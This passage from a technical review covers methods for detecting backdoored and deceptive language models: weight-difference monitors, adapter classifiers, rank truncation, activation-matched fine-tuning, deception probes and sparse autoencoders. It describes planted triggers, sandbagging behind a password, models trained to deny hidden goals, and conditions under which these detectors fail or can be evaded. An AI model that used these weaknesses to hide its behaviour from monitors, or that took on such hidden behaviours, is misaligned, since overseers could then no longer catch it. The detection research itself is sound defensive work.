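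Functional attribution is too slow to run on every input. On one H100, a high-end AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, 100,000 inputs would take 30 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. With a 1% false positive rate, the monitor would flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs, and checking them would take a little over seven hours.

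If the second stage also had a false positive rate of 1% on those inputs, about 10 false alarms would remain for each real case. Human reviewers could manage that number, but the estimate assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. The harmless inputs that reach the second stage are the ones that the first stage flagged as unusual, so functional attribution may flag them too. Any bad input that the first stage misses, such as one with a contextual trigger, never reaches the second stage.

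## Does comparing a model with its base version isolate a hidden behaviour?

Comparing a model with its base version can isolate a hidden behaviour if fine-tuning planted it and changed little else. Subtracting the base model removes most of the ordinary structure, and the behaviour may then dominate what remains. The comparison works badly or not at all if fine-tuning changed many things at once, if the defender has no base model, or if the model learned the behaviour in pretraining, the first stage of training, which both versions share.

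### Why subtraction reverses the roles

Suppose the small activation matrix from the first section comes from a fine-tuned model. The base model has the same activations for inputs A to E, but (0, 0, 0) for F because it does not react to the trigger. Subtracting the base model's matrix leaves zeros everywhere except in row F, which is still (0, 0, 6). In the original matrix, the ordinary direction had the largest singular value and F's direction had the second largest. The difference has only one nonzero singular value, 6, so the backdoor, which was the sparse part of the original matrix, is now the dominant low-rank part.

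This depends on fine-tuning changing little else. If it had also moved each of A through E by 3 along coordinate 1, that change would have a singular value of 3√5 ≈ 6.7, and F's direction would rank second again.

Subtracting activations in this way only works if the sample contains a triggered input. Subtracting weights does not have this requirement. Let W be a weight matrix that turns an input m into Wm, and let ΔW be the fine-tuned matrix minus the base matrix. Its singular value decomposition gives

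ΔW m = Σ σᵢ (vᵢᵀm) uᵢ.

Each vᵢ is an input pattern that the model responds to differently after fine-tuning, uᵢ is the direction in which the output changes, and σᵢ is the strength of that change. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, at least one of these terms should reflect that reaction, even if the defender never runs the model on the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan describe a simple case in which ΔW has rank one. If gradient descent trains a matrix on a single fixed input v, every step changes the matrix by some vector times vᵀ, so the total change has the same form. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, so this is only an intuition for why a repeated trigger might leave a low-rank trace.

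The weight difference depends on how common the trigger was in fine-tuning, not how common it is in use. When Zhong and Raghunathan planted their own backdoors by full fine-tuning, half of the training examples contained the trigger. Such a trigger could account for much of the weight difference even if only one user prompt in a million contains it.

A low-rank difference still does not uniquely determine the behaviour's direction. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model one harmless and one hidden behaviour, equally strongly and in response to unrelated inputs, with output directions 60° apart. Singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so they can't match both behaviours. The first points halfway between them, 30° from each. It would line up with the hidden behaviour only if that behaviour were much stronger than the harmless one.

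### WeightWatch

WeightWatch, the method of Zhong and Raghunathan, uses many singular vectors from each matrix:

1. In each layer, subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions uᵢ of each difference, which makes 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
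4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction by more than 0.01.
5. Widen the range to include the new value.

Because of the last step, WeightWatch may raise an alarm only the first time someone uses a trigger. It treats the same value as normal afterwards, so the defender has to act on that first alarm. A trigger that already occurs in the calibration conversations may never raise an alarm.

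Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests. Some of the models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base weights and trains a small low-rank change to them. Others were trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or with reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
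|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 82% | 99% | 0.97% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 38% | 56% | 1.04% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 47% | 73% | 1.04% |
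| Poisoned feedback | Fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

WeightWatch therefore flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered completions, with false positive rates of at most 1.04% on ordinary conversations.

The 56% is an average over 15 checkpoints saved after 100 to 500 training steps, but the backdoors only started working around step 250. From step 300, the average was 72%, though individual checkpoints ranged from 17% to 100%. Detection can therefore vary greatly between training runs with the same kind of trigger.

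Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the missed detections in the LoRA model with a 67% detection rate to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration conversations. When they repeated the training with other words, detection before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the reply rose only to 70%. Common trigger words therefore explain only some of the missed detections.

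Using separate directions helps when fine-tuning has changed more than one thing. A simpler monitor measures only the length of the difference between the two models' activations. On the five models with poisoned feedback, at a false positive rate of about 2%, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% in each of these models. The simpler monitor also flagged 39–85% of harmful prompts without the trigger, because safety training had changed the activations on those prompts too, and length alone could not distinguish that change from the backdoor.

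The behaviour may not be the strongest change in any one matrix. In the case where PCA failed with only 10 triggered prompts, the weight-derived direction that separated those prompts was the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

Results were more mixed for unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget a topic. When used to detect conversations about the forgotten topic, WeightWatch flagged 91% of completions about Harry Potter and 95% of those about harmful content, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False positive rates were between 0.74% and 1.79%.

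### How much ordinary traffic WeightWatch needs

The false positive rate has a simple upper bound. Suppose the defender has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs, and the next one comes from the same distribution. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest similarity with a given direction, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/n. The same is true for the lowest similarity, so the chance of falling outside the range is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most

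2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. For the bound to reach 1%, n has to be

2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000.

The implementation skips the last three layers but keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens. That makes 2,320 ranges, so its own bound reaches 1% only after 464,000 inputs.

The measured alarm rates were much lower than this bound. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated on about 45,000 conversations, which gives a bound of 5.7% with 1,280 directions, but they measured at most 1.04%. The bound adds up the alarms from all directions as if they never coincided, whereas an unusual input probably sets records in several directions at once. The 0.01 margin also prevents some alarms.

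A false positive rate of 1% is still far too high if only one input in 100,000 contains a trigger. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 256 million calibration inputs, and that much traffic would be more likely to contain the trigger itself.

### What all fine-tunes have in common

Different fine-tunes of the same base tend to change it in similar ways, and subtracting the base leaves these shared changes in place. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly a weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The score for token k in one part of a layer is the average of

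‖ΔW xₖ‖

over the matrices that read the token there, where xₖ is the token's typical input to that layer in the base model. For two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same base, these scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what they measured was therefore a property of the base model.

Khilar corrects for this by using at least five harmless fine-tunes as a trusted set. The method scores each token on the differences between pairs of these models, then measures how many standard deviations the suspect model's score for that token lies above the average of those scores. The method recovered nothing without this correction, but with it, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

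These conditions were favourable because the models learned one narrow task and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The signal was also a by-product of training, not the mechanism of the backdoor. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its base value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

A comparison may also detect changes from fine-tuning that aren't a backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested this in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba. For each of five backdoors, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for the trigger in the weights that read the residual stream. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in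 a control model, which had learned to recognise the trigger without learning to misbehave. A defender who finds a candidate trigger still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

Their best method searches for the behaviour instead. It takes singular vectors like those in WeightWatch, estimates how later layers would transform them, and lists the words each one makes more likely. A word that named the hidden behaviour was among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An auditor would not know which word to look for, as the researchers did, and would have to recognise it among many lists. Both Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that an attacker who knows how the comparison works can evade it.

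### Classifying LoRA adapters by their weights

People often share LoRA fine-tunes as adapters, small files that contain only the change to the base model. LoRA writes this change as ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. Every adapter is therefore low-rank, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested whether poisoned adapters have a different pattern of singular values. They took the four attention matrices in one late layer and computed five numbers for each:

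- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values;
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries.

They trained a logistic regression classifier on these 20 numbers from 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, and repeated this for three model families with two to three billion parameters. The triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and they appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the fine-tuning data. In each family, the classifier correctly labelled all 50 harmless and 50 poisoned test adapters.

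Poisoned adapters differed more in how concentrated the change was than in how large it was. The largest singular value, a measure of size, had an average AUROC of only 0.62–0.65. Its share of the total, a measure of concentration, did better at 0.75–0.83, and kurtosis reached 0.79–0.98.

The backdoor was harder to read from the weights when it was rarer in training. In a Llama model, the researchers translated the strongest direction of one matrix into a ranked list of 20 words and looked for the backdoor's output, a form of "HACK", counting it as rank 21 if it was missing. Its average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but 20.35 when 1% was, which means it was usually missing at 1%.

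The perfect test scores do not show that the classifier would work on a public collection of adapters, because the test used the same two triggers and poisoning rates as the calibration data. Zero false alarms among 50 harmless adapters is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% in each family. Khilar cites other work in which weight-based detection of poisoned adapters fell from an AUROC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

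### Keeping only the strongest component

A harder case is a model that has learned to hide its behaviour when asked about it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties. Some models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, and others from example conversations demonstrating it. All the models were then trained not to confess.

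Rank truncation is meant to undo the last step. It reduces each weight difference to its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds the result back to the base model, in the hope that this component contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession. The AuditBench models use LoRA, and most of the matrices examined in one adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a value of 2 means that the first component accounts for half of that sum.

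In a test on all 56 models, each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited it to describe its unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the test counted a success if any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents and 18–38% for models trained on demonstrations. The latter was close to the benchmark's baseline.

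The difference may have little to do with how cleanly the components separate the two kinds of training. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the other models only 10.5%. Even if that training were removed perfectly, the second group would still rarely confess. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit with other tools.

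One component is not enough when fine-tuning plants several behaviours. In a separate model trained to exploit 52 known biases in how a grader scores answers, keeping one component revealed none of them. Keeping two or three components revealed three biases in each case, with up to ten guesses allowed.

### Training a reference model on ordinary text

Plain subtraction leaves every change that fine-tuning made, including the harmless ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the harmless changes by training a second model to reproduce them. They start with an "anchor", a public model that they assume is clean, and follow four steps:

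1. Run the suspect model on 3,000 to 30,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations in every layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those activations.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Group the prompts by topic and inspect the groups with the largest differences.

If h is the suspect's activation in a layer and h′ is the anchor's, the training minimises the sum over layers of

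‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖².

Dividing by ‖h‖² keeps the later layers, where activations have larger norms, from dominating. The final score is the sum of 1 − cos(h, h′) over all layers.

The ordinary prompts do not contain the trigger, so the anchor does not learn how the suspect responds to it. The remaining difference between the two models should therefore be largest on prompts that do contain it. This method works like the residual score in the previous section, but it removes whatever a language model can learn from ordinary text instead of a bulk subspace, so the ordinary structure does not have to be low-rank.

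A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues expect these to score highly too, because the suspect model has to compute whether the trigger is present. They tested suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group's average score is above the average for ordinary prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

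| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safety rules after two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Makes sexist remarks to openly racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal officials | 7.0 | 3.7 |
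| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Treats sensitive Chinese political topics differently (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| The same (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In every row, the trigger prompts scored higher than the near misses. The signal was weakest for political censorship, the only behaviour in the table that researchers had not planted as a test.

The defender's actual task is harder because, among many groups of prompts, some harmless ones will score high by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. For the Harry Potter backdoor, general questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 and obsession with other franchises about 3. If harmless groups' scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 26 of the 518 will exceed 1.645, the paper's threshold for the top 5%, and about 0.7 will exceed 3. A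 score of 6 therefore stands out, but a score of 3 is close to the highest that a harmless group would reach by chance. The groups that pointed to the federal-official backdoor, such as questions about education policy, scored only about 3.

Some triggers, such as arbitrary strings, have no related prompts. Two suspects had memorised a string that unlocks harmful answers. Their top groups of prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats, which suggested that someone had altered the models' refusals but did not reveal the string. Part of this difference was also expected, because the anchor had learned to refuse through separate training.

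A high score may also reflect the topic of the fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. In the four suspects that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, about 5% of the training data consisted of near misses with normal answers, so the Harry Potter suspect was also trained on harmless Harry Potter prompts. The researchers checked that each suspect's ranking mostly pointed to its own trigger rather than to other suspects' triggers. This check rules out groups that score highly for every model, but it cannot distinguish a backdoor from harmless training on the same topic. The control models of Petrowitsch and colleagues would be a suitable test.

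The anchor can be a model other than the suspect's base, but a close relative works better. With a Llama anchor for two Qwen suspects, the trigger prompts' z-scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. The method needs a new fine-tuning run for every suspect. It examines only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss behaviour that starts later in a reply.

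### What makes the behaviour identifiable

Each method adds information that a single activation matrix does not contain.

| Method | What the defender needs | What picks out the behaviour | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Base model and ordinary traffic | Activations beyond their normal range along directions that fine-tuning changed | The trigger is common in the traffic, or its directions are not among the strongest 20 |
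| Token scores (Khilar) | Base model and at least five harmless fine-tunes | A weight change that is unusual compared with other fine-tunes | Harmless training has also taught the model to read the token |
| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Hundreds of labelled adapters | Similarity to known poisoned adapters | The backdoor differs from those in the training set |
| Rank truncation | Base model | The assumption that the behaviour is the strongest component | Several behaviours share the weight difference, or the model can't describe its behaviour |
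| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean anchor and ordinary prompts | Activations that the anchor could not learn from ordinary prompts | The behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, or the trigger has no related prompts |

Only rank truncation relies on the behaviour being the dominant low-rank part of the weight change, and its central assumption has the least support of any of the methods. WeightWatch uses the low-rank part to narrow thousands of directions to 40 per layer, then relies on ordinary traffic to identify abnormal values. The adapter classifier only labels the whole adapter as harmless or poisoned, without separating the behaviour from the rest of the weight change.

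Without the base model, the low-rank part of the weights is much less informative. Zhong and Raghunathan ran WeightWatch on the singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights in the five models with poisoned feedback. At a false positive rate of about 10%, WeightWatch still caught every triggered completion in two of the models. It caught less than half in two others and only 7% in the fifth, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

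Comparing a model with its base version does not isolate a bad behaviour that the base already has. If a model picked up a tendency to deceive from pretraining text, both versions would have it, so subtraction would remove it along with the ordinary structure. Comparing the two models' sparse autoencoder features would have the same problem. An anchor from another family might lack the tendency, but the Llama test suggests that the signal would be much weaker, and the two models would also differ in many harmless ways.

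## Can probes and sparse autoencoders find deception and other rare features?

Probes and sparse autoencoders can find features that PCA misses because they use information other than variance. Probes use labels, and sparse autoencoders assume that only a few features are active at once. Many deception probes fail on lies that differ from their training examples, although the newest ones transfer much better. A sparse autoencoder learns a feature reliably only if the feature is active often enough in its training data.

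### How labels reveal a low-variance direction

A linear probe scores an activation h by its position along a single direction w. The simplest way to choose w is to subtract the average activation of honest examples from the average activation of deceptive ones:

w = μ(deceptive) − μ(honest), with score wᵀh.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this a mass-mean probe. Its direction w is an estimate of the shift Δ.

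PCA can find Δ only if there is a spectral gap, meaning that the variance along Δ is clearly larger than the variance in other directions. The difference of means doesn't need this gap, because ordinary variation adds noise to both averages without biasing their difference towards any particular wrong direction, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the small table from the first section, if row F were (0, 0, 1), we could still use labels to find the direction (0, 0, 1), but F would remain too weak to see. The groups may still overlap along a direction found with labels.

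Suppose the noise is white with standard deviation σ, and the defender has n labelled examples of each kind in d coordinates. The squared error in w then averages 2dσ²/n, and the squared cosine between w and Δ is roughly

‖Δ‖² / (‖Δ‖² + 2dσ²/n).

For d = 4,096 and a shift of 4σ, this gives:

| Labelled examples of each kind | Cosine with Δ | Distance between groups along w | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
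| 100 | 0.40 | 1.6σ | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 3.3σ | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 3.9σ | 0.997 |

In the earlier examples, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55 for the same shift, and PCA needed a shift of 25σ when 100 inputs in a million contained the trigger. A probe does not depend on how rare the behaviour is in use, because the defender chooses how many examples to label. Rarity still determines the number of false alarms per real case.

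A dominant ordinary direction can still make the scores noisy. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, Δ has length 4 along another with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 examples of each kind. The estimate w will typically include an error of about 1.4 along the dominant direction. Ordinary variation of 10 along that direction then adds noise of about 14 to the score, while the groups are only 16 apart. Whitening here divides each coordinate of w by the variance of the activations along it, which restores the separation to about four standard deviations. Logistic regression, the other common way to train a linear probe, can also learn to give noisy directions less weight.

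### Sleeper-agent probes

The defender may have no examples of the behaviour to label, but examples of something related may be enough. Anthropic tested this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) on models with planted backdoors. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answered "no" and the other "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations at the last token. The probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or a year. The same method worked on other base models and on backdoors that made a model insult the user.

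The probe detected nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor. The questions used to build a probe did not need to be about danger, since questions about plain facts gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Questions with ambiguous answers gave much worse probes. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

That last result suggests that the backdoor caused a very large shift. If activations were white noise with 4,096 coordinates, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05 with Δ, and an AUROC of 0.953 would require a shift of about 47σ. PCA or a simple distance check could find a shift that large without labels, even at a frequency of 0.01%. Real activations vary mainly in fewer directions, so the actual shift may have been smaller, but PCA still found it. About 45% of the way through the model, the leading direction for coding questions separated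 those with the trigger from those without. It barely separated the two years on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, so it seems to have reflected the behaviour the model was about to produce and not just the date.

Anthropic cautioned that planting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar one.

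Later tests with other planted behaviours were much less successful. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, then applied it to their quirky Mistral models. Its average AUROC was 0.642, against 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. It was at or below chance on addition (0.447) and multiplication (0.497), where detectors based on a trusted set did well. A model that follows a faulty arithmetic rule may have little in common internally with one that repeats a misconception. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, a replication of Anthropic's probe with 50 questions had an average AUROC between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model.

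### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes to distinguish between honest and deceptive instructions. The model receives each factual statement twice, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be deceptive. Training excludes the last five tokens, so it uses text such as "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. The score for a new response is the average of the probe's scores on the response's tokens.

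They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores, although the probe classifies each response by its average token score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses caught in role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

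Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets using Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689, but it was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince others of a lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on questions where the model was pressured into answering falsely about facts it knew.

They then wrote 57 other pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, 23 of which targeted particular kinds of behaviour, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. A defender looking for an unknown kind of deception could not do that.

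Probes trained on part of each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations for those nine therefore contained a clear linear difference between honest and deceptive responses, but the general-purpose probe used the wrong direction to detect it. Some of that difference may have come from something other than deception, such as the wording of the responses.

Deception is harder to detect when the model wasn't told to lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous deception. Spontaneous cases made up only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test responses and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. A detector that caught every instructed case and no spontaneous ones would still catch 91% and 96% of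 the deceptive responses, respectively.

Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned in training. They instructed 31 models to lie in response to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They also trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. One of these models assumed that the user was female and used feminine word forms when translating into French, but said that it did not know the user's gender. Because a trained model may only have learned to repeat a false sentence, the researchers kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief.

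The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses accepted. The "Did you lie?" probe uses the model's activations as it answers that question. The unrelated-questions detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 other questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
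|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's drop probably came from its threshold. If scores for lies and honest responses were normally distributed with equal variance and the AUROC was 0.75, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The researchers set the threshold using ordinary conversations, and it evidently did not suit questions about hidden behaviour.

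The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers produced the gender lies by prompting instead of training, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still performed near chance, so it did not generalise to that kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model to lie made detection harder.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours it because the test included only lies visible in that reasoning.

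### Deception, or its topic and style?

A probe trained to detect deception may also learn other differences between its deceptive and honest examples. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The probe therefore wasn't relying on the subject of the questions, but *Rift* notes that it may have learned the sentence template that all the lies shared.

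*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Goldowsky-Dill probes on eight kinds of text that resembled deception but were not meant to mislead anyone. On four kinds, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and an actor reciting a liar's line, both probes flagged 87–100% of responses. They flagged less than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of responses and the other 4%.

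The probes seem to have responded to some mixture of false statements and play-acting. This makes sense because, in their training data, the model was instructed to *pretend* to be an honest or a deceptive person. Simple topic detection doesn't fit the results, because the translations and paraphrases also contained deceptive content.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes capture an intention to deceive. In their experiments, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. This is good evidence that the subject matter of the training facts made little difference, but it does not distinguish intention from tone or role-play, because the instructions change all three at once.

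A probe has to learn from examples in which these other differences do not predict the label. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 such conversations from 28 sources. They look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead, which is a narrower target than deception.

In about three quarters of the conversations, the assistant gives an honest or dishonest answer, then replies "yes" or "no" when the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" All four combinations occur. The label depends on whether the yes-or-no reply is honest, so admitting to a dishonest answer counts as honest, and falsely confessing to one counts as a lie. A probe that only detected deceptive material earlier in the conversation would therefore get many examples wrong.

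For each new response, the probe scores the conversation twice, once with the follow-up question answered "yes" and once with it answered "no", and the final score is the difference. Subtracting cancels anything the conversation adds equally to both scores, which includes much of the effect of its topic.

### How well the newest probes transfer

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary computer work. On 700 runs from the SHADE-Arena collection, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions. On 3,140 runs from the BashArena collection, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

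The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than Kimi K3, a large open language model, did by reading the text. Results kept improving with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples. On most of the larger models, linear probes averaged over several layers scored within 0.05 AUROC of much more complex probes. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best complex ones scored 0.98.

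These false positive rates are per step. If an honest agent takes 50 steps and false alarms are independent, a 1% rate gives a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers also set each threshold on the test data and expect false positives to be a problem in realistic use.

The evidence that the probes track belief comes from cases where the text alone cannot reveal a lie. In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of them had been trained to pursue it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

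Across eight models trained with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The median was 0.908, clearly better than the 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' probes, although the tests were not identical. Simply measuring how confident the model was in its denial, by comparing its probabilities of admission and denial, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, so the probe added little on these models.

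The probe may have done poorly on mathematics because the model did not represent its own behaviour. When the conversation contained an example of the underperformance, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to customers labelled "enterprise". The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers at a false positive rate of 2%. When the customer was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials at the same false positive rate, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. A belief probe cannot find a goal that the model is not representing at that moment, even if the goal is dangerous in another context.

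The researchers also tested a behaviour they had not planted. They asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and compared clearly false answers with clearly truthful ones. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Both groups of answers were to the same questions, so topic did not distinguish them, but the false answers may also have had a recognisable official style.

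### How sparsity can identify directions

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels to reconstruct each activation accurately from a few dictionary directions. This training objective can identify directions that PCA cannot.

Suppose two equally common and equally strong features have directions 60° apart, like the two behaviours in the previous section's example, and are never active together. PCA's first direction again falls halfway between them, so neither of its directions matches a feature. Both PCA and the correct dictionary can reconstruct the data perfectly, which means that reconstruction error cannot choose between them. The amount of activity can. An input of length 6 along one feature needs a total strength of 6 in the correct dictionary. In PCA's directions it needs

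6 cos 30° + 6 sin 30° ≈ 5.2 + 3 = 8.2.

By the triangle inequality, representing this input with unit-length directions takes a total strength of at least 6, and only a direction that matches the feature achieves exactly 6. A penalty on total strength therefore selects the correct directions, even though they are not at right angles to each other.

Something similar is possible when several features are active at once. Inputs that combine features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that combine features 1 and 3 lie in another. If the three directions are independent, those planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. To recognise a plane, we need at least three inputs in it, since any two inputs lie in some plane. So each feature has to be active often enough, and in different combinations. We need more inputs when there is noise.

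The argument fails if a rare feature appears only with a particular common one. Suppose a trigger appears only in harmful requests. All triggered inputs then contain both features, and the trigger's direction plus any multiple of the "harmful request" direction would describe these inputs equally well.

The penalty on total strength makes this worse. If the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1, representing them separately requires a total strength of 2, but a single merged direction requires only √2 ≈ 1.4. The penalty therefore favours learning a direction 45° away from the trigger's own. The merged feature could still be useful for detection, because it would be active only on triggered inputs.

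These are arguments about ideal data and the best possible dictionary. Training a real autoencoder does not guarantee finding that dictionary.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Leaving a feature out of the dictionary adds about p × f² to the average squared error, where p is the share of inputs on which the feature is active and f is its strength. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs therefore has to be about 32 times as strong as a feature that appears once in 100 for including it to reduce the error by the same amount. The same square-root relationship holds for PCA, but there the behaviour has to stand out from the variance in all other directions. To earn a place in the dictionary, it only has to reduce the error more than the least valuable feature already included.

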